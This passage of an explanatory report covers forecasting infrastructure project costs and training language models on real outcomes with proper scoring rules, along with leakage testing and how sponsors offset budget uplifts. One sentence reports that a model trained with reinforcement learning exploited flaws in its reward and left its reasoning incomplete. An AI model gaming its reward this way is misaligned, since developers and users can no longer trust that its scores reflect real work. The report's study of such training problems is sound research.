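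The researchers tested the model on invented project networks and standard benchmark datasets. In the invented projects, a program determines how delays spread, which gives an advantage to a model built around the same kind of spreading. The results show that the structure is useful when delays behave this way, but not how accurate the model would be on a real railway.

A model can also appear to learn from outcomes while still depending on the plan. Vu, Rauf and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Construction Management*, forecast the progress of one Swedish power line with about 1,000 tasks. They trained a neural network on 100 simulated projects, made by randomly varying the planned durations. Until the first progress reports arrived, the network had learned only from the plan and the chosen amount of variation. If every planned duration had been a third too short, its first forecast would have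 been too short too, unless the researchers had chosen variations that allowed for it. Adding real progress every week gradually corrected this, and the final model's average error was 11%. This may be the best method available to a company without past records, but the early forecasts are not grounded in outcomes.

### When outcomes are missing

Many offices have thousands of estimates but very few reliable records of final costs. Each method for handling the missing costs depends on an assumption that the incomplete records alone can't confirm.

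**Auditing a sample.** Suppose a ministry has 2,000 projects whose sponsors reported final costs averaging 1.10 times the estimates. The ministry doesn't trust these reports, so it audits 100 projects chosen at random and finds that their true ratios are on average 0.12 higher than reported. The corrected average is

1.10 + 0.12 = 1.22

Combining the audits with the reports gave the ministry a more precise estimate than the audits alone would have. If true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 audits has a standard error of 0.05. If the differences between true and reported ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the correction is 0.02. The same method can correct a model's predictions for unaudited projects.

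The audits have to be random, or the ministry has to know each project's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. If auditors pick projects that look suspicious, the correction estimated from those audits will be too large for other projects.

**Modelling each source's bias.** If several people estimate the same quantity, a model can learn how each of them tends to be wrong. Nagpal, Tillman and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Consensus*, did this for 7,999 analysts who forecast the earnings of 200 companies. Their model sorts analysts into groups and describes each group's forecasts as

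forecast = α × actual value + β + random error

They worked with changes in earnings, not levels, and estimated α and β from past results. For a new forecast, the model reverses the formula and combines the corrected figures. On data from 2014 to 2019, it was more accurate than the simple average and the other methods in nearly all comparisons. Ordinary regression corrected the forecasts well on the training data but did worse on new data, which suggests it had fitted chance patterns in past results.

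The method assumes that biases are linear and that they last. The second assumption may be only partly true of analysts. When Knicker and colleagues randomly swapped errors among analysts who covered the same company, the spread of accuracy among analysts hardly changed, which suggests that few are consistently better than their peers.

The method also needs a reference point, so Nagpal and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0 for one group, which assumes that group is unbiased. A modeller can check whether this is reasonable against past outcomes, but without them the estimates can show only how the sources differ from each other. If three consultants price a bridge at 80, 90 and 100, the first estimate is the lowest, but all three may be too low.

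**Working backwards from bids.** Economists can infer a bidder's expected cost without seeing any outcomes if they assume that firms bid in their own best interest. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) showed how in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions*. In a contract auction where the lowest bid wins, a firm with expected cost c chooses its bid b to maximise its profit if it wins, b − c, times its chance of winning. A higher bid earns more but wins less often. At the best bid, the two effects balance, and

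c = b − (1 − G(b)) / ((n − 1) × g(b))

where n is the number of bidders, G(b) is the share of rival bids below b, and g(b) is the density of rival bids at b. All of these can be estimated from a record of past bids.

Suppose there are five bidders and bids are spread evenly between 100 and 140. Then 1 − G(b) is (140 − b)/40 and g(b) is 1/40, so the formula reduces to c = b − (140 − b)/4. A firm that bids 100 expects a cost of 90, and one that bids 120 expects 115. The low bidder takes a larger margin because it can raise its price and still have a good chance of winning.

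The basic version assumes that firms know how many rivals they have, care only about expected profit, have independent costs and do not collude. It also assumes that the contracts are similar enough to compare. For public works, the most important assumption is that the winner is paid only its bid. Suppose a firm expects the work to cost 110 and to earn another 20 by overcharging for later changes. It bids as if its cost were 90, so the formula gives 90. The result looks like an honest cost estimate but is 20 too low, and the buyer will end up paying more than the bid.

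Even when all the assumptions hold, the formula recovers only what the firm expected to spend, which is a version of the honest estimate H. That could help an auditor judge whether a bid was far from the bidder's real expectation. The formula doesn't correct sincere optimism, because a firm that wrongly expects to spend 90 makes the same bid as a firm that correctly expects to spend 90.

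## Training language models on outcomes

The models in the last section learn from tables, but much of what people know about a project's risks is in prose, such as ground surveys, council minutes and objectors' letters. A language model can read these. Developers mostly train language models on outcomes with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

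For a bridge that a city decided to build in 2014, the steps would be:

1. Collect the documents that existed on the day of the decision, and nothing later.
2. Ask a question with a checkable answer, such as whether the bridge will open by the end of 2018. The model reasons in writing and then states a probability.
3. Look up what happened.
4. Score the probability against the outcome.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to make reasoning like that in the better-scoring answers more likely.

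The developers can already look up how this bridge turned out, but they have to keep the later documents away from the model.

### Scoring a probability

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. A common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a project has a true chance of 0.3 of finishing on time. Saying 0.3 has an expected loss of

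0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

and saying 0.6 has an expected loss of

0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30

If the true chance is q, the expected loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

Under some sensible-looking scores, such as absolute error, reporting the true probability doesn't minimize expected loss. If an event has a probability of 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.30. A model trained on absolute error would learn to assign a probability of 0 to any event with a chance below one half.

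A single project's outcome gives little evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose the model answers the question four times, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward (here the negative Brier score) with the average of its group. The difference determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

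| Forecast | Push if late | Push if on time | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.145 | −0.255 | +0.025 |
| 0.3 | +0.095 | −0.105 | +0.035 |
| 0.5 | −0.065 | +0.135 | −0.005 |
| 0.6 | −0.175 | +0.225 | −0.055 |

If the project finishes on time, training favours 0.6, the worst of the four forecasts. Training favours the correct forecast, 0.3, only on average over many projects, so the method needs many outcomes.

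### Experiments on news events

*Future-as-Label*, by researchers at Lightning Rod Labs, applies these steps to the news. They took articles published up to a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about the following days or weeks. A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and recorded what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. The researchers then trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 of these questions. All the events happened after Qwen's original training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

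The reward was the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The researchers tested the model on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten bands of forecasts.

| Model | Brier, generated questions | Calibration error | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error |
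|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same, median of seven answers | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the original model was barely better. After training, it beat a model seven times its size. Averaging several answers from the untrained model improved accuracy much less than training did.

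In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, GLM-4.5-Air, to find its own articles, whereas the previous model was given them. GLM-4.5-Air could search a news archive, read articles and run calculations, but could see only what had been published by the forecast date. They trained it on 1,028 events from the betting market Polymarket and had it forecast most of them on several dates, which gave 3,965 combinations of event and date.

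On new events from March to May 2026, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are higher than those in the table because many questions have several possible answers and the score adds up the errors on all of them. Giving every answer an equal probability would score 0.771. The answer the model rated most likely was correct on 50.5% of questions after training, up from 41.6%. The trained model was still less accurate than the betting market's probabilities, as measured by the log score.

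Ye and colleagues also trained a version on the same events with only one forecast date for each, which scored 0.668. Forecasting on several dates helped most when the outcome was more than two weeks away. This is encouraging for projects, because finished ones are scarce and a model could forecast a railway's outcome at several approval stages. But those forecasts all share one outcome, so three forecasts of one railway provide less information than one forecast for each of three railways.

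The researchers gave different models the same sets of articles to see where the improvement came from. The articles that the trained model had found improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model's better forecasts from the same articles improved the score by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately.

Ye and colleagues also found that one step in standard GRPO can undo the benefit of a proper score. The step divides each push by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In the example with four forecasts, the rewards vary more when the project finishes on time, so the division shrinks the pushes from on-time projects more than those from late ones. By their formula, the model would then learn to forecast about 0.22 when the true chance is 0.30. They left out the division, and *Future-as-Label* also omits it. In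 test runs that included it, the Brier and log scores got worse but the share of favourite answers that were correct hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that share could miss the problem.

By late 2026, the best machine forecasters were about as good as professionals on questions like these. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.94). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

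Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared new models with human forecasts from 2024. That objection doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which the people and the bots forecast in the same season.

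### Proper scores that train differently

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which proper score a developer uses, given that all proper scores have the same ideal answer. They trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 news questions, changing only the score. They used the log, Brier and spherical scores and two from the beta family, which lets a developer choose the range of probabilities in which errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near one half. The table gives results on 965 other questions.

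| Score used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The Brier and log scores have the same best forecast but penalize other forecasts differently. Suppose a cost doubles after the model had forecast that this was unlikely. Raising the forecast from 1% to 10% would have reduced the Brier loss by 0.17, about twice as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. It would have reduced the log loss by 2.3, nearly 13 times as much as the change from 50% to 60%. With unlimited data and a perfect training method, both scores would produce the same model, but in 200 training steps, the log score focuses training far more on correcting confident mistakes.

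This fits the log-trained model's low calibration error. The model trained on the Brier score was slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. Turtel and colleagues estimated that it improved mainly through better information, rather than less bias or less random variation between answers, and that the log-trained model's answers varied least. A funder who needs to rank 50 applications might therefore prefer the Brier score, while the log score might suit one who will act on a single answer about a possible disaster.

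These preferences are tentative because most of the comparison is based on one training run per score. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs, the small differences in overall performance changed from run to run, though the difference in how the two models improved was more stable. The models also wrote answers of very different lengths during training, so they used different amounts of computing.

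### Scoring a cost or a duration

A funder usually wants a range of costs with probabilities. One could ask the model for the chance that a library costs less than 100 million, less than 110 million and so on, and add up the Brier scores. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates the Brier score over all possible thresholds. It is also a proper score, and equals twice the average quantile loss over all levels.

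For a language model, it is easiest to ask for the cost or duration several times and treat the answers as a sample. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, use this version:

CRPS = (average distance from forecasts to outcome) − ½ × (average distance between forecasts)

The second average covers all pairs, including each forecast paired with itself. Lower values are better. The first term favours forecasts close to the outcome, and the second stops them from all bunching at one value.

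Park and colleagues reward each answer by how much its removal would worsen the group's score. In their example, the forecasts are 3, 4 and 8 and the outcome is 5. Squared error would penalise the 8 the most. The CRPS of the three forecasts together is 0.89, where lower is better. It would be 1.00 without the 3 and 1.25 without the 8, so the 8 contributes more. If these are months, the 8 is the only forecast that allows for the project taking longer than 5 months. Training with this reward can therefore preserve a useful pessimistic answer.

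CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, so errors on larger projects count for more. A 20% error on a billion-dollar tunnel would count a thousand times as much as a 20% error on a million-dollar roof. Scoring the logarithm of the overrun ratio avoids this.

Developers can also train a model to predict which band an outcome will fall into, as *GPU Forecasters* (2026) does with eight bands for a program's speedup. For overruns, the bands might be below 20%, 20–50% and above 50%. If the overrun is 10%, the Brier score gives the same penalty for putting 100% probability on the middle band as for putting it on the top band. A ranked score adds up the errors in the cumulative probabilities, so the penalty is 1 for the middle band and 2 for the top band.

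### Rewriting the records or correcting the answers

A simpler approach is to edit the old documents. If a sponsor asked for 80 million and the bridge cost 100 million, the developer changes the 80 to 100 and trains the model on the edited document as ordinary text. The log score and ordinary text training both use log p, so they favour the same probabilities in the long run. The two methods differ in practice because the old documents contain no reasoning that leads to 100. Predicting tokens also gives no credit for near misses, so if the document has 100, a model that expected 99 can get the same penalty as one that expected 500.

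Editing also makes the documents false. The cost breakdown would still add up to 80, and the model would learn that applicants ask for what bridges really cost. Leaving the application unchanged and adding the final cost on a separate line avoids both problems.

Park and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on measured properties of computer programs and molecules. When Qwen3-4B saw only a few examples, its predictions of how long graphics-chip programs would run had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the actual times. Supervised training on about 6,000 measured times raised this to 0.61. Reinforcement learning gave 0.60 with squared error and 0.66 with CRPS. Most of the gain came from having real outcomes as labels, and using CRPS instead of squared error added a little more. This is an easier problem than budgets because running times come from a machine, not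 from people with a stake in the numbers.

The two methods can also work together. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model trained only with reinforcement learning exploited flaws in the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. Training it first on examples of written reasoning fixed this.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its answers. If a ministry finds that projects with a stated 60% chance of finishing on time do so 30% of the time, it can replace 60% with 30%. This works even with models whose parameters the user can't change. It also needs far fewer outcomes than training does, because the ministry has to estimate only one or two numbers. The ministry can also include the overrun record of similar projects in the prompt, since models tend to repeat a base rate they are given.

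Simply correcting the original model's forecasts could have produced much of the gain that *Future-as-Label* reports from training. On the generated questions, the original model's calibration error was 0.173. Shifting the forecasts in each band to match the observed frequency would have cut the Brier score by at least 0.173², or 0.030, which is two thirds of the 0.045 gained by training. On the Metaculus questions, it would have cut the score by at least 0.047, compared with 0.068 from training. This correction uses the outcomes of the questions being corrected, so one fitted to earlier questions would have done somewhat worse. The experiment didn't include such a correction, so its results don't show how much training adds to one. Other models could benefit from correction too, since language models' forecasts are often poorly calibrated, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and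 Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026).

Training can do some things that a correction can't. If a model gives 60% to both a bridge on rock and a bridge on mud, any correction based only on the stated probability will leave the two equal, but training could teach the model to look for the ground survey.

### Good estimates as labels

Since single outcomes are noisy, a developer might prefer to train on a good estimate of the probability. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, compared the two in a simulation. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. A small model got about 75% right when scored against the answer, but only about 65% when scored against a random yes or no drawn with that chance, which was no better than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

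Levy then trained small models on the current prices of 512 Polymarket questions. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave estimates closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model with more recent training data. This comparison measures agreement with the market, not accuracy about events. When he trained on real outcomes instead, the models learned to answer 50% to every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that he had used the standard-deviation step in GRPO and that this weakens his results for outcomes. *Future-as-Label* and *ALPHABET* both left out that step and show that models can learn from outcomes alone.

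A market price is an estimate made by people who lose money if they are wrong. A project's sponsor may gain from a wrong budget, so the budget has little noise, like a market price, but is less accurate. For projects, the closest equivalent to a market price is an estimate corrected by reference class forecasting, such as 125 million for the library that its architects estimated at 100 million. Developers could start by training a model on such corrected estimates and switch to outcomes later. At first, the model would learn any error that came from choosing the wrong reference class.

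### Labelling documents by source and purpose

Developers can also label the slanted documents and use them without deleting or falsifying anything. They put "funding application, competing for a grant, decision stage" above the bridge's application and "final account" above its accounts. A language model already picks up some of this difference from the documents' wording, but labels make it explicit, so that a user can ask for either kind of figure.

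The labels should contain only what someone could have known when the document was written. A label such as "application for a project that later overran" would not help with a new project. Applications and accounts for the same project should share an identifier so the model can learn how their figures are related.

A more ambitious hope is that a model would learn from such labels how much to believe new documents. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that this is possible in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random codes and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about those people. The training data also included definitions linking each code to a person. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for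 definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new codes, some with each tag, but without questions. The model answered questions about the new people better if the definition had the reliable tag. It had learned to absorb more from that source, even though the definitions under both tags were now true. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was stronger in larger models. The effect disappeared when the tag didn't predict whether a definition was right.

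Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they used toy data and don't have a full explanation. Puzzlingly, when they asked the model directly for a person's name, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment with two invented news outlets, in which models learned to give the same answer as the more reliable outlet.

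These experiments show that a model can learn whom to believe, but they didn't test whether it can learn how far to adjust a number, which budgets require. The unreliable definitions were wrong, so the best response was to ignore them. A sponsor's budget of 80 million is too low but still informative, so the best response is to multiply it by 1.25.

A later benchmark, Learn2Discern, attributes altered answers to real news outlets with known reliability ratings. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the benchmark distinguishes misjudging a source from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement. Better labels mainly help with misjudged sources. The benchmark also shows the limits of giving each source a single rating, because a source's credibility depends on the claim. A contractor's bid is excellent evidence of the price at award but much weaker evidence of the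 final bill. Labels that give a document's purpose and stage would be more useful here than a general trustworthiness rating.

### From news questions to projects

The main experiments used questions about news, mostly with outcomes within three months. There is some evidence that the skill carries over to new questions. The *Future-as-Label* model improved on human-written questions as well as generated ones, and Ye and colleagues' model also improved on a second benchmark, FutureX. But these questions also covered current events over similar periods.

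Project outcomes can take years to arrive. Suppose a model's original training data ends in 2025 and a developer wants outcomes that aren't in it. A railway approved in 2026 might not open until 2033. Outcomes of older projects are available now, but the model may have memorized them, so little-known projects such as school roofs are safer training examples than famous ones such as opera houses.

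There are also fewer projects to train on. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl had 258, while *Future-as-Label* used 5,120 questions. A bank with thousands of software tasks or a company with a large archive of schedules could come closer to that number. But projects that finish in the same year are affected by the same inflation and labour shortages, so a thousand of them may contain much less information than a thousand unrelated events.

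Long tails make the shortage worse. If 2% of projects cost more than three times their estimates, a training set of 250 projects would have about five such cases. A model could be well calibrated on ordinary overruns and still be badly wrong about the extreme ones, which affect the average cost most.

The mix of training questions can also give a model a habit that doesn't transfer. In Turtel and colleagues' training data, only 27% of the answers were yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did. This habit suits news questions, many of which ask whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline. On questions about a project, it would lower the model's probability that a bridge will open on time, which looks realistic, but also its probability that the bridge will go over budget, which is optimistic. Developers can reduce this problem by asking each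 training question in both positive and negative forms.

A search of preprints found no study that trained a language model this way on the final costs or durations of real projects. The nearest test is in *Forecasting Sales Delay through Time-aware Analysis of Sales Events in Textual Reports* (2026), which uses dated written reports to predict how late a sale will be. Turning off written reasoning in two Qwen3 models raised the average error by about 8, evidently in days, because the models had been using that reasoning to work out the delay from the dates in the reports. This suggests that progress reports contain usable information about delay, but a sale has far fewer parts than a railway, so the result may not carry over to large projects.

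*CEQuest* (2025) tests language models on interpreting construction drawings and making estimates from them. These skills help produce a first estimate, but predicting how far the final cost will differ from that estimate is a separate task. For now, the case for training on project outcomes rests on the news experiments and on the statistical models in the last section.

### Milestones as earlier outcomes

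A developer who can't wait until 2033 can train on milestones. For a railway, the questions might be whether it gets planning permission by March, whether the main contract costs less than 400 million and whether the first tunnel is finished within two years. These questions have answers within months or a few years, and one project can provide a dozen. They are also more like the questions on which the method has worked.

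Early milestones can still be a poor guide to how a project will end. Many ING software projects fell behind only at their last few milestones, and a model trained mostly on the early milestones of such projects would learn that projects stay on schedule. Developers therefore need data from some complete projects to learn how early progress relates to the final result.

Milestones also bring back the original problem, because the people who report them often have something to gain. A contractor who gets paid when the foundations are finished may report them finished when a tenth of the work remains. Suppose 60% of milestones are truly on time, and contractors report a quarter of the late ones as on time. The reported share is

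0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70

A model trained on the reports would learn to say 70%, even with a proper score.

Managers can also meet a milestone by postponing it. If a project falls six months behind and the sponsor approves a new schedule, managers can then report that everything is on time. The developers should keep the original dates and score estimates against them. They should also be careful about who looks up the outcome. In the news experiments, a language model did this by reading later articles. For a bridge, the later article may be a press release announcing that it opened "on budget" even though the city had raised the budget twice.

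Some milestones are harder to misreport, such as a safety inspector's certificate or the first day passengers can buy a ticket. Others leave a record with someone with different interests, such as a bank that processed the payment. For the rest, the ministry can audit a random sample and correct the average, as with final costs.

After training a model on milestones, the developers can use the few final outcomes they have to correct its forecasts of total cost. If 60 finished projects that weren't used in training cost on average 10% more than the model forecast, the developers could reasonably multiply its forecasts by 1.10. If the ratio of cost to forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4, the 10% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the ministry should update the correction as more projects finish.

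## Testing the model and watching how estimators respond

A model that corrects old estimates well can still fail once a ministry starts using it. Its test may have included information that nobody has when making a real forecast. Sponsors and managers may also change their behaviour when they know a model will correct their figures. The ministry therefore needs to test the model before adopting it and keep checking it afterwards.

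### The acceptance test

The ministry splits its records by date. With a cut-off at the end of 2015, the model is trained only on projects that had finished by then and tested on projects estimated later. A road estimated in 2012 and finished in 2019 belongs in neither group, because nobody knew its final cost in 2015. With a random split, projects built during the same surge in steel prices would end up in both groups, and the model would appear to predict the surge. The ministry also has to wait for the test projects to finish, or the test would cover only the quick ones.

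The ministry then compares the forecasts with final costs, for the same scope and in the same year's prices. It should report both the average signed error and the average size of the errors, because a model that is always 20 too low leaves a budget short, while errors of 20 that are equally often high and low tend to cancel out. It should run the same test on the raw estimates and on a plain uplift calculated from the training projects. If the model isn't more accurate than the uplift, the ministry might as well use the uplift, which is easier to explain.

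All of this should be repeated for groups with different incentives. Suppose the test has 100 projects that each cost 100. As in earlier examples, sponsors competing for funds submit estimates of 70 and those with assured funds submit estimates of 95, but now only 20 of the projects are competing for funds.

| Forecast | Average size of error | Signed error, all | Signed error, assured funds | Signed error, competing |
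|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 10.0 | −10 | −5 | −30 |
| Uplift of 11% | 8.9 | 0 | +5.6 | −22.2 |
| Model | 6.4 | 0 | +4 | −16 |

The model has the smallest errors and no overall bias, but it makes competing projects look 20 cheaper than other projects that cost the same. This could be because it has no funding column, or because it was trained on few competing projects and pulled their forecasts towards the general average.

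Real results are noisier. If the errors for competing projects had a standard deviation of 40, an average over 20 projects would have a standard error of about 9, and a bias of −16 could just barely be due to chance. The bias would still be worth investigating, because there is a reason to expect it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of traffic forecasts for 234 rail and road projects. Deliberately slanted forecasts were given as a main cause of the inaccuracy for 25% of the rail projects, which often compete for grants, and for none of the road projects.

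Next, the ministry counts how often costs stayed within the 50% and 80% figures. With 40 test projects, correct 80% figures will usually cover the costs of between 27 and 37. Figures with only a 70% chance of being enough would cover about 28, which is also in that range, so a test of this size detects only large errors.

The measure also has to suit the kind of estimate. Odeck and colleagues compared the costs of large Norwegian roads with their P85 estimates, which should be enough 85% of the time. Costs averaged 13% above the P85 figure for 18 projects estimated before outside review began in 2000, and 11% below it for 22 later ones. A P85 figure should be higher than the average cost, so this doesn't show that the road authorities had started to overestimate, as the study concluded. Six of the 22 later projects exceeded their P85 figures, when about three should have, so the estimates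 may have been too low, though chance alone would produce six or more about 10% of the time. The study's finding that outside consultants were more accurate has the same weakness, because its measure of accuracy favours P85 figures that are close to the average cost.

*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) proposes rules for matching the evaluation measure to the estimate and applies them to 69 large Norwegian government projects. The 50% figures were nearly unbiased and the ranges were reasonably well calibrated, but the ranges didn't help identify which projects had more uncertain costs. A model with the same fault can still pass an overall count of how often costs exceed its 80% figures. If simple roads exceed theirs 5% of the time and an equal number of tunnels do so 35% of the time, the overall rate is the expected 20%. The count should therefore be repeated by type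 of project as well as by incentive.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date gets into the test. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through a model's inputs from leakage through its training data.

A language model may have read about how a project turned out. Given the 1957 papers for the Sydney Opera House, it could "forecast" the final cost of 102 million dollars from memory. Removing the building's name wouldn't help much, because few other concert halls have a roof of concrete shells. Signs of this problem are that the model does much better on famous projects than on obscure ones, and that its accuracy drops for projects that finished after its training data ends.

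Changes in prices or building methods could also cause that drop. A model trained only on the ministry's tables is a useful comparison because its training data includes no news coverage. If the language model's average error rises from 10% on older projects to 25% on recent ones, while the table model's rises only from 22% to 24%, the more likely explanation is that the language model had memorized the older outcomes. A low error alone is weak evidence of memorization, because some outcomes are easy to predict.

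Later information can leak into the inputs when an office revises its project files. It may overwrite the planned opening date after each delay, or update the contract value after each change, and still label the column "estimate". The overrun ratios then cluster unusually close to 1, and forecasts for the day of approval are nearly as accurate as those made just before opening. The ministry can check for this by rebuilding the inputs from dated copies, such as the papers the council voted on. If the average error then rises from, say, 8% to 25%, the original test depended on later information.

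The safest test is to file forecasts for projects that are still under way and wait for the results. Some forecasts can be checked early against milestones. Replaying old decisions with a frozen archive is quicker, but Xu and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how closely such results agree with live performance.

### How a sponsor can undo an uplift

Suppose a sponsor needs a figure of 100 on file to win approval for a project that will cost 125. The ministry announces that it will add 25% to every estimate. The sponsor submits 80 and the ministry raises it to 100, so the correction has no effect. If the ministry later recalculates the uplift from the new records, the sponsor can adjust its estimate again.

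| Situation | Estimate submitted | Figure on file | Cost / estimate submitted | Cost / figure on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 100 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25% uplift, no response | 100 | 125 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 25% uplift, full response | 80 | 100 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Refitted uplift of 56%, full response | 64 | 100 | 1.95 | 1.25 |

If estimators respond to the uplift by submitting lower estimates, the ratio of actual cost to the submitted estimate will rise. To detect this, the ministry must keep the submitted estimate as well as the corrected one. It should also compare the ratio with that of similar projects without an uplift, because a run of difficult sites or a change in prices could raise it too. In practice, estimators can lower their estimates only so far, since an engineer would notice an estimate of 64 for work that normally costs twice as much.

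A model with many inputs is harder for sponsors to offset than a fixed percentage, unless they can run the model on their drafts. They could then keep adjusting the estimate, or the wording if a language model reads the application, until the forecast is low enough.

There is little evidence on how often sponsors lower their first estimates because they expect an uplift. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several papers warning that this may happen, but report no measurement of it. Denmark would be a good place to look. According to Svejvig (2025), transport projects there get a fixed reserve of 50% at the first review and 30% (15% for roads) at the second. A railway sponsor who wants a budget of 100 after the second review can work out that an estimate of 77 is enough, because the reserve adds about 23.

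British results suggest that sponsors didn't offset the whole uplift. If they had, overruns against the corrected budgets would have stayed as high as before, but in Park's comparison they fell to 5%. Some of that fall probably came from a different mix of projects, and sponsors may still have offset part of the uplift. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* measures overruns against estimates without any contingency, which is the right baseline, and finds a median of 18% for 202 British roads. But it pools roads from before and after 2004, when the uplifts were introduced. Comparing the two groups would be a simple test.

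### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even if sponsors report honestly, a forecast that becomes a budget can affect what the project costs, because managers may spend all of a generous budget and cut the project to fit a tight one.

Some evidence suggests that budgets get spent. In *Managerial Mental Accounting and Downstream Project Decisions*, Baucells, Grushka-Cockayne and Hwang (2024) model a project leader who is attached to the first plan and so adjusts its scope, cost and timing too little when new information arrives. This is theory, but it gives a reason why the first budget could matter whether it is too high or too low. *Room to Manoeuvre* cites a survey in which 36% of respondents said that their organisations didn't manage the use of contingency money, so there may be little to stop people spending it.

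A Danish railway is a counterexample. Parliament approved 11.5 billion kroner for a new line from Copenhagen to Ringsted, including a reserve of 2.6 billion. Halfway through construction, the rail agency expected to spend 8.2 billion, which would leave the whole reserve untouched and save another 0.7 billion. This was still a forecast, and important contracts remained unsigned. The *Report on the new capital budgeting model* (2015), by Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, warns that the budgeting method could lead to systematic overestimation.

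The same agency expected to use all of the 4.3 billion reserve for the railway signals that Themsen studied. But the project was in serious trouble, with completion delayed from 2021 to 2030 (Rigsrevisionen, 2021), so this doesn't show that the agency spent the money because it was available.

If managers do spend what they get, retraining can push forecasts steadily upward. Suppose four libraries need 90, 100, 110 and 140. A model correctly forecasts the average, 110, and each library gets that budget. The first three spend all of it and the fourth still needs 140, so the average cost is 117.5. The model retrains on these costs and budgets 117.5 for each of the next four libraries. If their needs are the same, the average cost rises to 123, then to 127 in the next round, and eventually approaches 140. The forecasts come closer to the recorded costs each time, even though the libraries need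 no more money than before.

Scope cuts can have the opposite effect. A model retrained on the costs of railways that dropped stations to stay within budget will forecast too low a cost for a railway that keeps all of its stations. Norwegian road projects have a list of simplifications to make if the budget is at risk. A ministry that recorded the cuts and their value could add that value back to the project's cost before retraining.

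Norway also limits access to the reserve. According to Odeck and colleagues, the agency usually works within the 50% figure and needs the ministry's consent to exceed it, while Parliament approves a limit slightly below the 85% figure. These limits should reduce the temptation to spend the reserve, but they don't show how strong that temptation was.

A ministry could measure how budgets affect spending by randomly giving some managers the 50% figure and others the 60% figure, with the same central reserve behind both. If the projects with larger initial budgets ended up costing more for the same work, the larger budget would be the likely cause. Modellers could then include the released budget as an input instead of mistaking its effect for the cost of the work.

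### Funding the projects with the lowest forecasts

A model can also bring back the selection effect. Suppose a ministry ranks equally useful projects by forecast cost and funds the cheapest. The funded projects will tend to include ones whose costs the model underestimated, just as the lowest of several honest bids tends to be too low. They will also include projects whose sponsors understated costs by more than the model allowed for.

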